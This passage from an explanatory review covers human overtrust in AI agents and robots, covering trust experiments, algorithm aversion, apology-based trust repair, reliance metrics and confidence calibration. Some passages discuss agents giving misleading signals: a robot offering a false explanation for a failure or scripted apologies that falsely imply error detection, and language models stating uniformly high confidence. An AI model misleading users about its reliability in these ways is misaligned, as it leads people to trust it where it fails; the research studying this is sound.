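| Checks per week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

As trust grew, people checked less, and 58% of the imaginary cats had died by the end. Checking less also meant that people saw less of the evidence that could have corrected their trust.

Initial trust averaged 6.5 after the good demonstration video and 3.5 after the bad one, but by the third week the averages were 8.2 and 7.3. The reviews made a smaller initial difference (5.3 versus 4.7), which disappeared within a week. After the robot failed, people who had read good reviews trusted it less than those who had read bad ones (3.0 versus 3.9), perhaps because they felt let down.

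Ullrich and colleagues conclude that personal experience quickly outweighs what people have seen or heard before. This seems right for trust ratings, but the evidence is less clear for behaviour. Of the cats whose owners had seen the good video, 64% died, compared with 52% for the bad video. The difference isn't statistically significant, but with about 55 people in each group, its margin of error is roughly 18 percentage points, so the video could have had a substantial effect.

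The delta rule describes these trust ratings only roughly. If everyone saw the average number of feeding results, a learning rate of about 0.17 reproduces the rise in the first week. With that rate, the rule predicts trust of about 9 at the end of the third week and about 5 after three failures. Actual trust rose less and fell further, so failures seem to have counted for more than successes. But the ratings covered more than the robot's chance of success, and the cat's death may have upset people.

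Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge the objection that anybody would trust a machine that had worked perfectly for three weeks, but reply that such patterns occur in real life, as when someone skis safely in an avalanche area many times before being killed. A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even someone who had checked on all 21 days couldn't have ruled out a failure rate as high as 13% at the usual 95% confidence level.

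Participants could also have protected the cat without knowing how reliable the robot was. Checking every second day, or three or four times a week, would certainly have saved it, and people averaged close to that many checks at the start. However, no real cat was at risk, and checking meant watching a dull video. Some people may have skipped checks because they wanted to see the jungle, whatever they thought of the robot.

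### Carrying trust from one task to another

People use the same chatbot for many tasks, whereas a feeding robot does only one. Biswas and colleagues had participants work on three tasks, in random order, with an AI assistant that gave scripted answers. The researchers set it to be right about 30% of the time when judging whether sentences were grammatical, 60% when planning a day's travel, and 90% when answering questions about pictures. These rates don't describe current models. Each task had ten questions. Participants answered each question themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of getting the next one right.

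People whose final estimate of the AI's accuracy on one task was 10 points higher started the next task with an estimate about three or four points higher. Someone who had just seen the AI do well with pictures would therefore tend to trust it too much on grammar. Some of this link could come from people who are optimistic about everything. But experience itself also seems to have carried over, because the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task predicted people's starting estimates when the analysis left out their own estimates from that task.

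People also corrected their estimates slowly within each task, changing them only about half as much as the researchers' statistical benchmark. That benchmark relied partly on participants' own predictions of how they would react to one success or one failure. People may therefore overestimate how readily they change their minds, as well as learn too slowly. They let the AI answer more often when they thought it was more accurate, and people who were more confident in themselves let it answer less often.

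Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over between tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. If well-made systems tend to be good at many things, success at one task is some evidence about another. The assistant's accuracy on one task did not predict its accuracy on the next, but participants could not have known this.

Trust should carry over from one task to another to the extent that both need the same ability or could go wrong for the same reason. A chatbot that has summarised one contract well will probably do well with a similar contract. Its summary is much weaker evidence that it can recall a court case correctly, because summarising a text doesn't require it to remember facts that aren't in the text. A failure on one task can also justify trusting an agent less on another. If a robot miscounts bricks because its camera is dirty, it may also misread labels.

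People may misjudge how well a robot's skills carry over to new situations because they are used to judging other people. Ullrich and colleagues point out that humans can often adapt a skill, as when a tennis player tries badminton, but a robot may have no response to a situation its designers didn't foresee.

Users can also apply what they learn from one system to others. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by Richardson, Sachin and Schecter in which people who saw one algorithm perform poorly became less willing to use unrelated ones. In another, by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AIs in general, and they generalised more from one AI to others than from one human to others.

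### Why people sometimes abandon an algorithm

People often stop using a good algorithm after it makes a few mistakes, which is unexpected if they learn slowly and forgive single errors. Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm even when it performs better than a human.

In their first experiment, 361 people used application data to forecast how well business students had done compared with their classmates. One group first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model, each followed by the true result. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

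The model was the better choice in all five experiments. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they forecast student performance, and 90–97% larger when they ranked American states by airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who hadn't. Of the 741 participants who saw both the model's results and human results, 83% saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

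In the first experiment, seeing the model's results lowered people's average confidence in it from 3.04 to 2.49 out of 5. Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because the model missed a student's true rank by about 23 percentiles on average. Their mistake was to learn less from their own errors, which were larger. Seeing their own results lowered their confidence in themselves only from 2.70 to 2.47, a drop that wasn't statistically significant.

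Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), by contrast, argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. They note that earlier results depended on the subject, with people relying on friends rather than software to recommend books, films and jokes. They add that the influential findings of algorithm aversion came from people who had seen an algorithm err.

People followed guide robots that had just got lost, so seeing errors can't be the whole explanation. Whether the errors are frequent and concern the task at hand probably matters more. Dietvorst's participants saw a long series of errors on the same task they were about to bet on. The guide robots had made only a few errors, all before the emergency began. The feeding robot made no errors during the trip until the fourth week.

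People are also more likely to abandon an agent if they think they can do the job themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this by making the bonus easier to earn for some participants. Those participants became more confident in their own forecasts and chose the model less often, although their confidence in the model was about the same. People also seemed more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts rather than their own, though this comparison is between separate experiments. Few people in a smoke-filled building have much confidence in their own plan, so they may be less likely to abandon an agent there.

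Dietvorst's participants had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. People may therefore avoid algorithms partly because they are reluctant to give up control. If so, aversion would be less of a problem with advisers that leave the final decision to the user.

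The same person can show both overtrust and aversion. Someone who expects an agent to be nearly perfect can lose more trust when it errs, as with the people who had read good reviews of the feeding robot. If that person then stops using an agent that still performs better than they do, they have gone from over-reliance to under-reliance.

### Apologies and other attempts at trust repair

After an error, designers can try to limit the loss of trust by having the agent apologise, explain what went wrong, promise to do better or show regret. Researchers call this trust repair. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues tested a combination of these responses in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), with 30 students and a four-legged robot that carried an arm and a small screen. In one task the robot fetched foam blocks for a wall the student was building, and in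 the other it counted the bricks left in a storage area.

In each task, the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face. It later failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 at each stage, starting at 65.3 after they read a short description of the robot.

| Stage | Fetching blocks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
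| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Share of lost trust regained | 44% | 38% |

Naderi and colleagues conclude that failure reduces trust faster than success builds it. Trust did fall by more points after failure than it rose after success, but this is because it was further from zero than it had been from 100. The delta rule measures each change as a share of that distance, and by this measure failure had no more effect than success here. Success at fetching blocks closed about 32% of the gap between the starting level and 100, while failure closed about 25% of the gap between the new level and zero.

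The apology after the failed delivery raised trust by 8.6 points, although the robot had achieved nothing new. This was not far short of the 11.2 points gained from a successful delivery. The students distinguished somewhat between the robot's manners and its ability. Their ratings of its warmth returned to the high 70s, while their ratings of its competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s.

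The study had no group whose robot failed without apologising, so some of the recovery might have happened without the apology. Trust barely changed during a pause after the apology, which suggests that time alone did little. Repeated failure also limited the effect of an apology. After one failure, 90% of the students were willing to give the robot another similar task, but after two only 63% were. In the Pepper experiment, too, trust fell sharply when the robot kept making mistakes, even when its manner was expressive.

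Jelínek and Fischer combined an apology with better behaviour. After their small humanoid robot turned against its human teammate, it admitted its faults, showed remorse and then did several trustworthy things, so that the apology would not be "cheap talk". Trust rose significantly, though the sample was very small. The design can't separate the effect of the apology from that of the good behaviour, but the behaviour at least gave people a reason to revise their opinion of the robot.

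In *Making an agent's trust stable in a series of success and failure*, Tsumura and Yamada (2023) tried to keep trust stable through empathy instead. They showed 198 people in Japan online videos of an animated agent that identified animals in pictures. It got three right, then three wrong, and kept alternating for five rounds. For half the participants, the agent used gestures and commented on its own performance, which the researchers intended as signs of empathy. Participants rated their trust on a scale from 11 to 77 after each round.

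| Round | Trust with empathy | Trust without empathy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all right) | 56.3 | 57.7 |
| 2 (all wrong) | 26.9 | 21.9 |
| 3 (all right) | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| 4 (all wrong) | 30.5 | 25.2 |
| 5 (all right) | 53.8 | 57.9 |

Trust averaged about 45 in both groups, so the empathic agent was not trusted more overall, but trust in it fell less after failures and rose less after successes. Tsumura and Yamada consider this steadier trust more appropriate. That is plausible if one round's results did little to predict the next, since the agent was right 60% of the time overall and trust swung between extremes among people without the empathic agent. But if the agent really had stopped working in the second round, keeping trust steady would have been a mistake.

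It's also unclear whether empathy caused the effect. Participants rated the agent's capacity for empathy only slightly higher when it gestured and commented (29.9 against 26.9, on a scale from 12 to 60). The comments may have mattered instead because they suggested the agent knew how well it was doing. The study measured only ratings, so it can't show whether participants would have followed the agent's wrong answers.

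### When an agent deserves a second chance

None of these experiments shows whether repair led to overtrust. The researchers scripted the agents' failures, so the agents had no natural level of reliability to compare with people's trust.

In principle, a user should trust an agent again after a failure if they have learned something that makes another failure less likely. Suppose a delivery robot brings the wrong box and explains that it can't read wet labels. If this is true, the user can go on trusting it in dry weather and check its deliveries when it rains. But a false explanation could be just as convincing, and would leave the user trusting the robot in the conditions where it fails.

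Users have reason to believe a robot's promise to do better only if the robot, or whoever maintains it, can correct the fault. An apology may show that the robot has detected its own error, which is useful because a robot that detects its failures can warn people about them. But if designers have programmed the robot to look sad whenever a user complains, the apology doesn't show that it detected an error, and any trust the apology restores in the robot's competence is unjustified.

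Apologies matter more when people doubt an agent's intentions, as they did with Jelínek and Fischer's robot, but even then, the agent's later behavior is better evidence. A user who doubts an agent's competence can give it a similar task where another failure would do little harm and be easy to spot. Some of Naderi's participants preferred that the robot fetch blocks because, if it brought the wrong one, they could see the mistake at once and send it back.

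## How overtrust is measured

To measure overtrust, researchers need to measure both how much the user trusts the agent and what the agent can do. In experiments, the agent's reliability is easier to measure than trust, because researchers know the right answers and often script the agent's mistakes. They measure trust either by asking people about it or by inferring it from what people do.

### Questionnaires

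Most trust questionnaires are lists of statements that people agree or disagree with. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had people rate four statements on a seven-point scale. Two were about whether the AI deserved trust in general, one about whether its support was reliable, and one about whether it would look after the person's interests. The trust score combines all four ratings, so it mixes beliefs about the AI's competence with beliefs about its intentions, which people may judge separately.

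Some newer scales measure these beliefs separately. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) describes the Trust in AI Scale, which covers ability, integrity, transparency and vigilance as well as overall trust. The Trust Of Automated Systems Test has separate scores for how well people think they understand a system and how well they think it performs. For robots, researchers can use the 40-item Trust Perception Scale-HRI, on which people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, function successfully.

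Robot researchers also use the Godspeed questionnaires, which Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009. People rate a robot on scales between opposite words, such as "machinelike" and "humanlike". Their answers produce scores for anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety, but not for trust. The safety score reflects how anxious or relaxed the person feels, not whether they think it is safe to follow the robot. In the UC Merced testbed, Holbrook and colleagues therefore used a separate scale to measure willingness to trust the robot in future.

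A high trust score can't show overtrust by itself, because the same score might be right for an agent that rarely errs and far too high for one that often does. Comparing the score with the agent's accuracy can't show it either, because the two have different units. In one group of Schemmer's experiment, trust averaged 4.45 out of 7, and the AI was right about half of the cases people saw. The score is slightly above the middle of the scale, but the middle means that people neither agree nor disagree with the statements, not that they expect the AI to be right half the time.

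Asking people how often they expect the agent to be right avoids this problem. Someone who says 90% about an agent that is right 70% of the time overestimates it by 20 percentage points. But a person's general estimate may poorly predict what they do in a particular case, as it did in Skitka's flying task.

Ventura and colleagues measured trust case by case. They showed 418 British adults an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, participants saw the image, a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas of the image that influenced the prediction. Participants rated how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was, and could earn a bonus for judging its quality well. The AI's performance varied between five sets of cases, so the researchers could compare each person's ratings with the performance that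 person had encountered.

Participants hardly distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. When people rate their trust in a single prediction, they may be guessing whether it is right. The participants' ratings also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned the correct diagnoses.

Some participants read an introduction warning that blurring or rotating an image could change the AI's prediction. This warning reliably affected calibration in ratings of individual cases, but not on the more general Trust in AI Scale.

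### Rates of following and switching

The simplest behavioural measure is the following rate, the number of times people follow an agent's advice divided by the number of times it gives advice. In an evacuation each person decides only once, so the rate is the share of people who follow. It measures over-reliance only when the advice is wrong, and it needs a baseline because some people might have done the same anyway. At UC Merced, a switched-off robot served as the baseline, and nobody went towards the danger without its directions.

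When people answer many questions, researchers can record their first answers, show them the advice and record their final answers. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two common measures:

agreement rate = final answers that match the agent's ÷ all answers

switching rate = answers switched to the agent's ÷ initial disagreements

Neither formula accounts for whether the advice was right. An excellent doctor would have a high agreement rate with an excellent diagnostic system even without looking at its advice.

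Researchers disagree about which cases to include in over-reliance and under-reliance rates. Suppose a person gives a wrong answer, the agent gives the same wrong answer, and the person keeps it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten took a traditional view, which counts this as over-reliance. Yet the person might have made the same mistake alone.

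Ten of the others followed Schemmer and colleagues, who exclude cases where the person and the agent agree at the start. They use two ratios:

relative AI reliance = right advice adopted ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the agent was right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the agent was wrong

Both ratios would be 1 for someone who always chose correctly between their own answer and the agent's. The over-reliance rate is 1 minus relative self-reliance, and the under-reliance rate is 1 minus relative AI reliance. With these ratios, a mistake is attributed to the agent only if the person first had the right answer and then gave it up. However, the ratios exclude cases where the person and the agent initially agreed, so they miss an effect of advice. In the drone simulation, people became much more confident when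 the robot agreed with them, including when they were both wrong.

Measuring the ratios can also change people's behaviour. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people over-rely less if they have to commit to their own answer before seeing an AI's advice. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed required this. The over-reliance rates in those experiments may therefore be lower than in everyday life, where people often ask a chatbot before they have thought about the question.

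### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure how far they move:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

If a visitor guesses that a tower is 100 metres tall, a guide robot says 160, and the visitor settles on 130, the weight is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5. The weight is 0 if the visitor ignores the robot and 1 if the visitor adopts its figure. The formula doesn't work when the advice equals the first estimate, and it gives erratic results when the two are close. For example, if the robot says 101 and the visitor changes from 100 to 103, the weight is 3.

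Whether a weight is too high depends on how accurate the person and the agent are. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination uses this weight:

best weight = person's average squared error ÷ (person's average squared error + agent's average squared error)

Suppose a visitor's estimate is typically off by 20 metres and the robot's by 10. The best weight for the robot's estimate is then 400 ÷ (400 + 100) = 0.8, so a visitor who moves halfway towards it gives it too little weight. If the errors were swapped, the best weight would be 0.2 and moving halfway would be too much. An average weight of 0.5 across visitors may mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half ignored the robot and the rest copied it.

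### Sensitivity and bias

Someone who becomes more willing to follow an agent will usually accept more of both its good and bad advice. Signal detection theory separates this willingness from the ability to tell good advice from bad. It assumes that good advice seems more convincing than bad advice on average, and that people follow any advice that seems convincing enough to pass a certain threshold.

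The hit rate, H, is the share of right advice that a person follows. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong advice that they follow. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper about when language models should act, sets out the standard formulas:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A sensitivity of zero means the person can't tell good advice from bad. A negative bias means they tend to follow advice, and a positive bias means they tend to reject it.

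Suppose Ana follows 84% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, while Ben follows 50% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice. Both have a sensitivity of 1, but Ana's bias is −0.5 and Ben's is 0.5. If the agent is right in half of their disagreements with it, both reach the right answer in 67% of those cases. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that studies of decision aids can miss differences like this if they measure only performance. It describes how an aid's design can change how much evidence people require before they decide, and reports that experts are affected too.

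The distinction matters when researchers test ways to reduce overtrust. A warning that made Ana behave like Ben would not make her any better at recognising bad advice. It would cut her over-reliance from 50% to 16% but raise her under-reliance from 16% to 50%, so researchers who measured only over-reliance could mistake it for a great success.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrests. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. The table compares these rates with those from two experiments and shows the sensitivity and bias calculated from each pair of averages. The rates for the drone simulation are the estimates that best fit its published results.

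| People and task | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone simulation, first experiment | 72% | 53% | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | 34% | 20% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, advice only | 30% | 28% | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, advice with explanations | 39% | 31% | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Averages like these can make people look less sensitive than they are individually, so small differences in sensitivity mean little. The differences in bias are much larger. The drone operators seem to have been about as good as the people in Berger's datasets at telling right advice from wrong, but far more willing to follow advice. This difference can't all be attributed to the robot, because the tasks also differed a great deal. People have less to base their own judgment on when a photograph disappears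 after 650 milliseconds than when they can reread a hotel review.

In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Participants who saw no explanations rejected 72% of the wrong advice and 70% of the right advice, so they were mostly just reluctant to change their minds. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the 72% as a sign that they were good at recognising bad advice. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised the share of right advice that people adopted from 30% to 39%, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Average trust scores hardly changed (4.45 and 4.40), so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the change in behaviour.

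The formulas need a correction when someone follows all of the right advice or none of the wrong advice, because z is infinite at 100% and at 0%. One common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the total. A person who follows right advice 25 times out of 25 then has a hit rate of 25.5 ÷ 26, or 98%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to measure how well people recognise AI teammates.

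### A worked example

Suppose a person and an agent disagree 40 times on a task with two possible answers. The agent is right in 25 of these cases and the person in the other 15. The person switches to the agent's answer in 20 of the 25 cases where the agent is right, and in 12 of the 15 where it is wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | 32 ÷ 40 | 80% |
| Over-reliance rate | 12 ÷ 15 | 80% |
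| Under-reliance rate | 5 ÷ 25 | 20% |
| Relative AI reliance | 20 ÷ 25 | 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | 3 ÷ 15 | 20% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | z(80%) − z(80%) | 0 |
| Bias (c) | −½ × [z(80%) + z(80%)] | −0.84 |
| Final answers that are right | 20 + 3 | 23 of 40 |

The person could have improved their score by following the agent more often, even though their behavior already looks like clear overtrust. They gave up 12 of their 15 right answers and followed bad advice as readily as good. Always following the agent would have given them 25 right answers, compared with 15 if they had ignored it, but it would also have raised their over-reliance rate to 100%.

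In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out that real experiments produce the same contradiction. People given AI advice often do worse than the AI would have done alone, which suggests that they should follow the advice more often. But when researchers count the errors, they find that most come from accepting wrong advice, so they report over-reliance.

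Guo and colleagues resolve this by defining reliance as the probability of following the agent when it and the person disagree, which is 80% here. People over-rely if they follow the agent more often than an ideally rational person with the same information would, and under-rely if they follow it less often. Whether 80% is over-reliance therefore depends on the information available to the person.

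| What the person could have known | Best possible score | Best switching rate | Verdict on switching 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the agent is right more often when they disagree | 25 of 40 | 100% | Under-reliance |
| Which answer is right in every case | 40 of 40 | 62.5% | Over-reliance |

If the person had no way to tell right advice from wrong, they lost two right answers by not switching often enough. If they could have recognised every right answer, they lost 17. Guo and colleagues' method divides the loss of 17 into two parts. A person who switches 32 times does best by accepting all 25 pieces of right advice and seven of wrong advice, which leaves 33 right answers. The person therefore lost seven answers by switching too often and another ten by switching in the wrong cases. The two losses need different remedies, since telling people the agent's overall accuracy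 might help with the first but would do little for the second.

Real tasks usually fall between these extremes. At UC Merced, participants could see or hear the danger, so it is fair to say that those who walked towards it relied on the robot too much. In the drone simulation, people had only a fading memory of a photograph, so their over-reliance rate is much weaker evidence about their judgement.

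Over-reliance doesn't prove overtrust, because trust concerns what a person believes about the agent. Suppose two people always follow the agent in these 40 cases, but one thinks it is right in 55% of disagreements and the other thinks it is right in 95%. The true figure is 62.5%, so the first underestimates the agent and the second greatly overestimates it, yet both have an over-reliance rate of 100%. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask them what they believe or see how they respond when the agent becomes less reliable.

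The scores above treat every wrong answer as equally bad, but abandoning a safe exit for a dangerous one is much worse than missing a shortcut. In the example, always switching to the agent's answer turns 15 right answers into wrong ones, while never switching leaves 25 wrong answers uncorrected. If losing a right answer does more than 1⅔ times as much harm as keeping a wrong one, never switching is better than always switching.

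The estimates are also imprecise because the agent was wrong in only 15 cases. A measured over-reliance rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate of about 55% to 93%. The person's true sensitivity could be as high as 0.9, which would make them fairly good at telling right advice from wrong. Researchers therefore need many disagreements per person, or many people, to estimate sensitivity precisely.

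### Movement, gaze and physiological signals

People's movements can show how they treat an agent before they make a final choice. In *Measuring trust with the Wayfinding Task* (Clements, Brübach and colleagues, 2023), people found their way through a virtual town with advice from two characters. A fact sheet or the characters' behaviour made one seem more trustworthy than the other. A task like this can test whether people tell a good adviser from a bad one, which a study with a single guide robot can't do.

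Besides gaze and grip, the UC Merced testbed records how far people stay from the robot, how much they move their heads and how wide their pupils are. Holbrook and colleagues treat head and eye movements as signs that people are searching for information, and pupil size and grip as signs of arousal. They also measure how unpredictable the movements are and how they change over time. With so many measures, some will by chance appear to predict who follows the robot. The researchers describe this work as exploratory and plan to retest any promising findings in preregistered studies, where the predictions and methods are published in advance.

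Gaze is probably the most useful of these signals, because it can show whether people looked at evidence against the agent. People who looked may over-rely on the agent as often as people who didn't, but a brighter exit sign might help only those who didn't look. Gaze still needs careful interpretation, since someone may stare at a robot because they depend on it or because they distrust it, and may look at an exit sign without taking it in.

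Physiological signals are even harder to interpret. Pupils widen in the dark as well as under stress, so wide pupils in a dark, smoke-filled corridor may not be a sign of stress. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* cites research on drone operators whose skin conductance was higher outdoors than in virtual reality, partly because of wind and humidity. It also cites an experiment in which people let a robot come closer in the real world than in virtual reality, so a given distance may not mean the same thing in both.

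Measuring brain activity has similar problems. *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues, 2024) used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, in a laboratory experiment on AI recommendations. EEG can help to show whether people are under too much strain to check advice properly. But workload isn't a measure of trust, since someone may be working hard because they distrust the advice and are checking it, or because the task is difficult.

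No level of a physiological signal corresponds to an agent being right 70% of the time. These signals can help explain why people follow an agent, but to identify overtrust, researchers also need to know what people did and whether the agent was right.

### Virtual and real settings

Much of the evidence on dangerous emergencies comes from virtual reality, so it matters whether people behave the same way there as in a real building. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* tested this in a preregistered study that recreated an earlier physical evacuation in a matching virtual building. In both versions, people followed a robot to a location and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit, although familiar exits were nearby.

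People's choice of exit, time to leave and trust in the robot were similar in virtual reality and in the real building. The researchers also used the virtual reality data to build models of how people move, which predicted evacuees' positions in the real building with an average error of 0.42 centimetres. They describe their study as the first to check whether people respond to a robot's emergency guidance the same way in both settings.

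This is good evidence that virtual reality can be used to study whether people follow a robot to an inconvenient exit. It is weaker evidence about whether they follow one into danger, because the robot's exit was distant but not dangerous. Participants' disbelief in the scenario also matters more when it includes flames or a gunman. If nearly everyone followed the robot in both settings, as they did in the surprise smoke alarm experiment by Nayyar and colleagues, the similar exit choices would also be a weak test of whether the settings affect people similarly, because following rates can be close to 100% even in settings that affect people quite differently.

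*Virtual reality check* (Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme, 2023) also found similar levels of trust in a real robot and in versions shown in virtual reality and on a screen. Neither the trust people reported nor the trust they showed in their behaviour differed significantly.

The 2026 comparison of virtual and real human-robot teams suggests that teams can work differently even when their trust scores are similar. Its 28 participants guarded computer servers in two university buildings with the help of patrolling robots, which sent alerts when they detected hackers. Half walked between the real buildings, while the others moved through a copy on a computer screen. All participants rated their trust before the task and after each of three 15-minute rounds, using 14 items from the Trust Perception Scale-HRI.

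Trust scores didn't differ significantly between the settings, but with only 14 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. In interviews, people in the real buildings said they trusted the robots partly because they were physically in the rooms, but preferred to check for hackers themselves. One called the robots "glorified security cameras". People in the virtual buildings trusted the robots because their alerts had been accurate, and were more willing to trust them with sensitive information.

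In the real buildings, people mostly stayed in the monitoring room and watched the robots' video feeds, while people in the virtual version patrolled more often. This difference may have had little to do with trust, since walking between real buildings is tiring. The researchers who analysed the interviews also knew which setting each participant had been in, which could have exaggerated the difference. Still, the trust score would not have shown that one group was checking the robots' work much more closely, and it didn't predict how well people performed in either setting.

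None of these comparisons measured how often people followed advice that was clearly wrong. A better test of overtrust would have a robot make the same harmless but obvious mistake in both settings, such as leading people into a locked room while an open exit was in view.

### The argument over measuring trust through reliance

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers treat trust calibration and appropriate reliance as different things but measure them in largely the same way. For example, researchers have measured both by counting how many times people follow an AI's predictions. In a typical experiment, they vary how trustworthy the AI is and see whether people's reliance on it changes.

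Researchers who measure trust only by whether people follow a robot can't tell when people follow it without trusting it. They would count the traveller who follows a station robot despite distrusting it as trusting the robot, and would do the same for a student who obeys an emergency robot only out of obligation. Designers might then try to lower the student's opinion of the robot, when the problem is that the student doesn't feel free to leave.

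Benk and Sokol also object to judging decisions by whether people followed correct advice. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI which path to take as a storm approaches. It correctly recommends the shorter path, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust in the AI's knowledge of distances was well calibrated, but the hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience. A measure of reliance on the AI's answer doesn't capture these options.

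They accept that trust calibration is useful for well-defined problems, where the options, goals and possible outcomes are known. But they object that researchers also apply it to open-ended problems, where there is no known correct answer to check against and people may change their goals while they decide. An AI can even influence those goals, and so change the standard by which people judge its advice.

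The best reply comes from Guo and colleagues' framework, which Benk and Sokol discuss. It separates reliance, the probability of following the agent, from people's ability to judge when the agent is likely to be right. It also measures mistakes by their consequences, which can include a head injury if researchers know how likely it is and how bad it would be. Benk and Sokol answer that the framework works only because it assumes somebody has already decided what the options and goals are.

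That limit matters less for overtrust than for decision-making in general, because a researcher needs some standard for what an agent can do before saying that someone trusted it too much. In a fire, few people would dispute that the aim is to get out alive. There may be no such standard for a chatbot's advice on whether to change careers, and an over-reliance rate would then mean very little. Researchers could still check whether the chatbot's factual claims were true and whether the person believed them.

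The framework does less to answer the complaint that researchers infer trust from behaviour, because reliance in Guo's sense is also behaviour. Researchers can address this by asking people, just before they choose whether to follow the agent, how likely it is to be right. Benk and Sokol's criticism doesn't apply to an experiment that records both this estimate and the choice, as Biswas and colleagues did in their delegation tasks. Suppose someone in an evacuation thinks the robot has a 20% chance of knowing a safe way out, but follows it even though they see an open exit. They are over-relying on the robot, but not because they overtrust its knowledge.

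## Showing users how sure the agent is

People could avoid much over-reliance if they knew which of an agent's answers to doubt. A confidence display uses words, numbers, images or movement to show them how sure the agent is of each answer.

### From an estimate to a decision

Designers first need an estimate of how likely the agent is to be right. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes the main ways to get one from a language model. Developers can use the probabilities the model assigns to the words it generates, ask the model to state its confidence, or ask it the same question several times and check how often its answers agree.

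Each method can mislead. A word's probability depends partly on phrasing, so a model that could equally well write "car" or "vehicle" may give each word a low probability even if it gives the fact itself a high one. Stated confidence may hardly vary. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that language models stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Comparing repeated answers can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, and generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

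The designers can then use past results to correct the estimate. If an agent has been right on only 70% of the answers where it stated 90% confidence, the display can show 70%. This works only if new questions resemble the old ones and the developer doesn't change the model in ways that affect its confidence.

Designers then have to present the estimate in a form that users notice and understand. To act on it well, users must compare the agent's chance of being right with their own. Koch describes research by Ma and colleagues in which people relied on AI more sensibly when their confidence in themselves better matched how often they were right. But people who use AI often misjudge how well they are doing. In an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, also described by Koch, a language model raised people's scores on a reasoning test by about three points, but they overestimated their scores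 by about four.

### Confidence calibration and its error

An agent has good confidence calibration if it is right about 90% of the time when it states 90%, about 60% of the time when it states 60%, and so on. Researchers usually measure departures from this with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

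expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of answers × |average confidence − accuracy|)

Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, half of them with 90% confidence and half with 60%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 | 0 |

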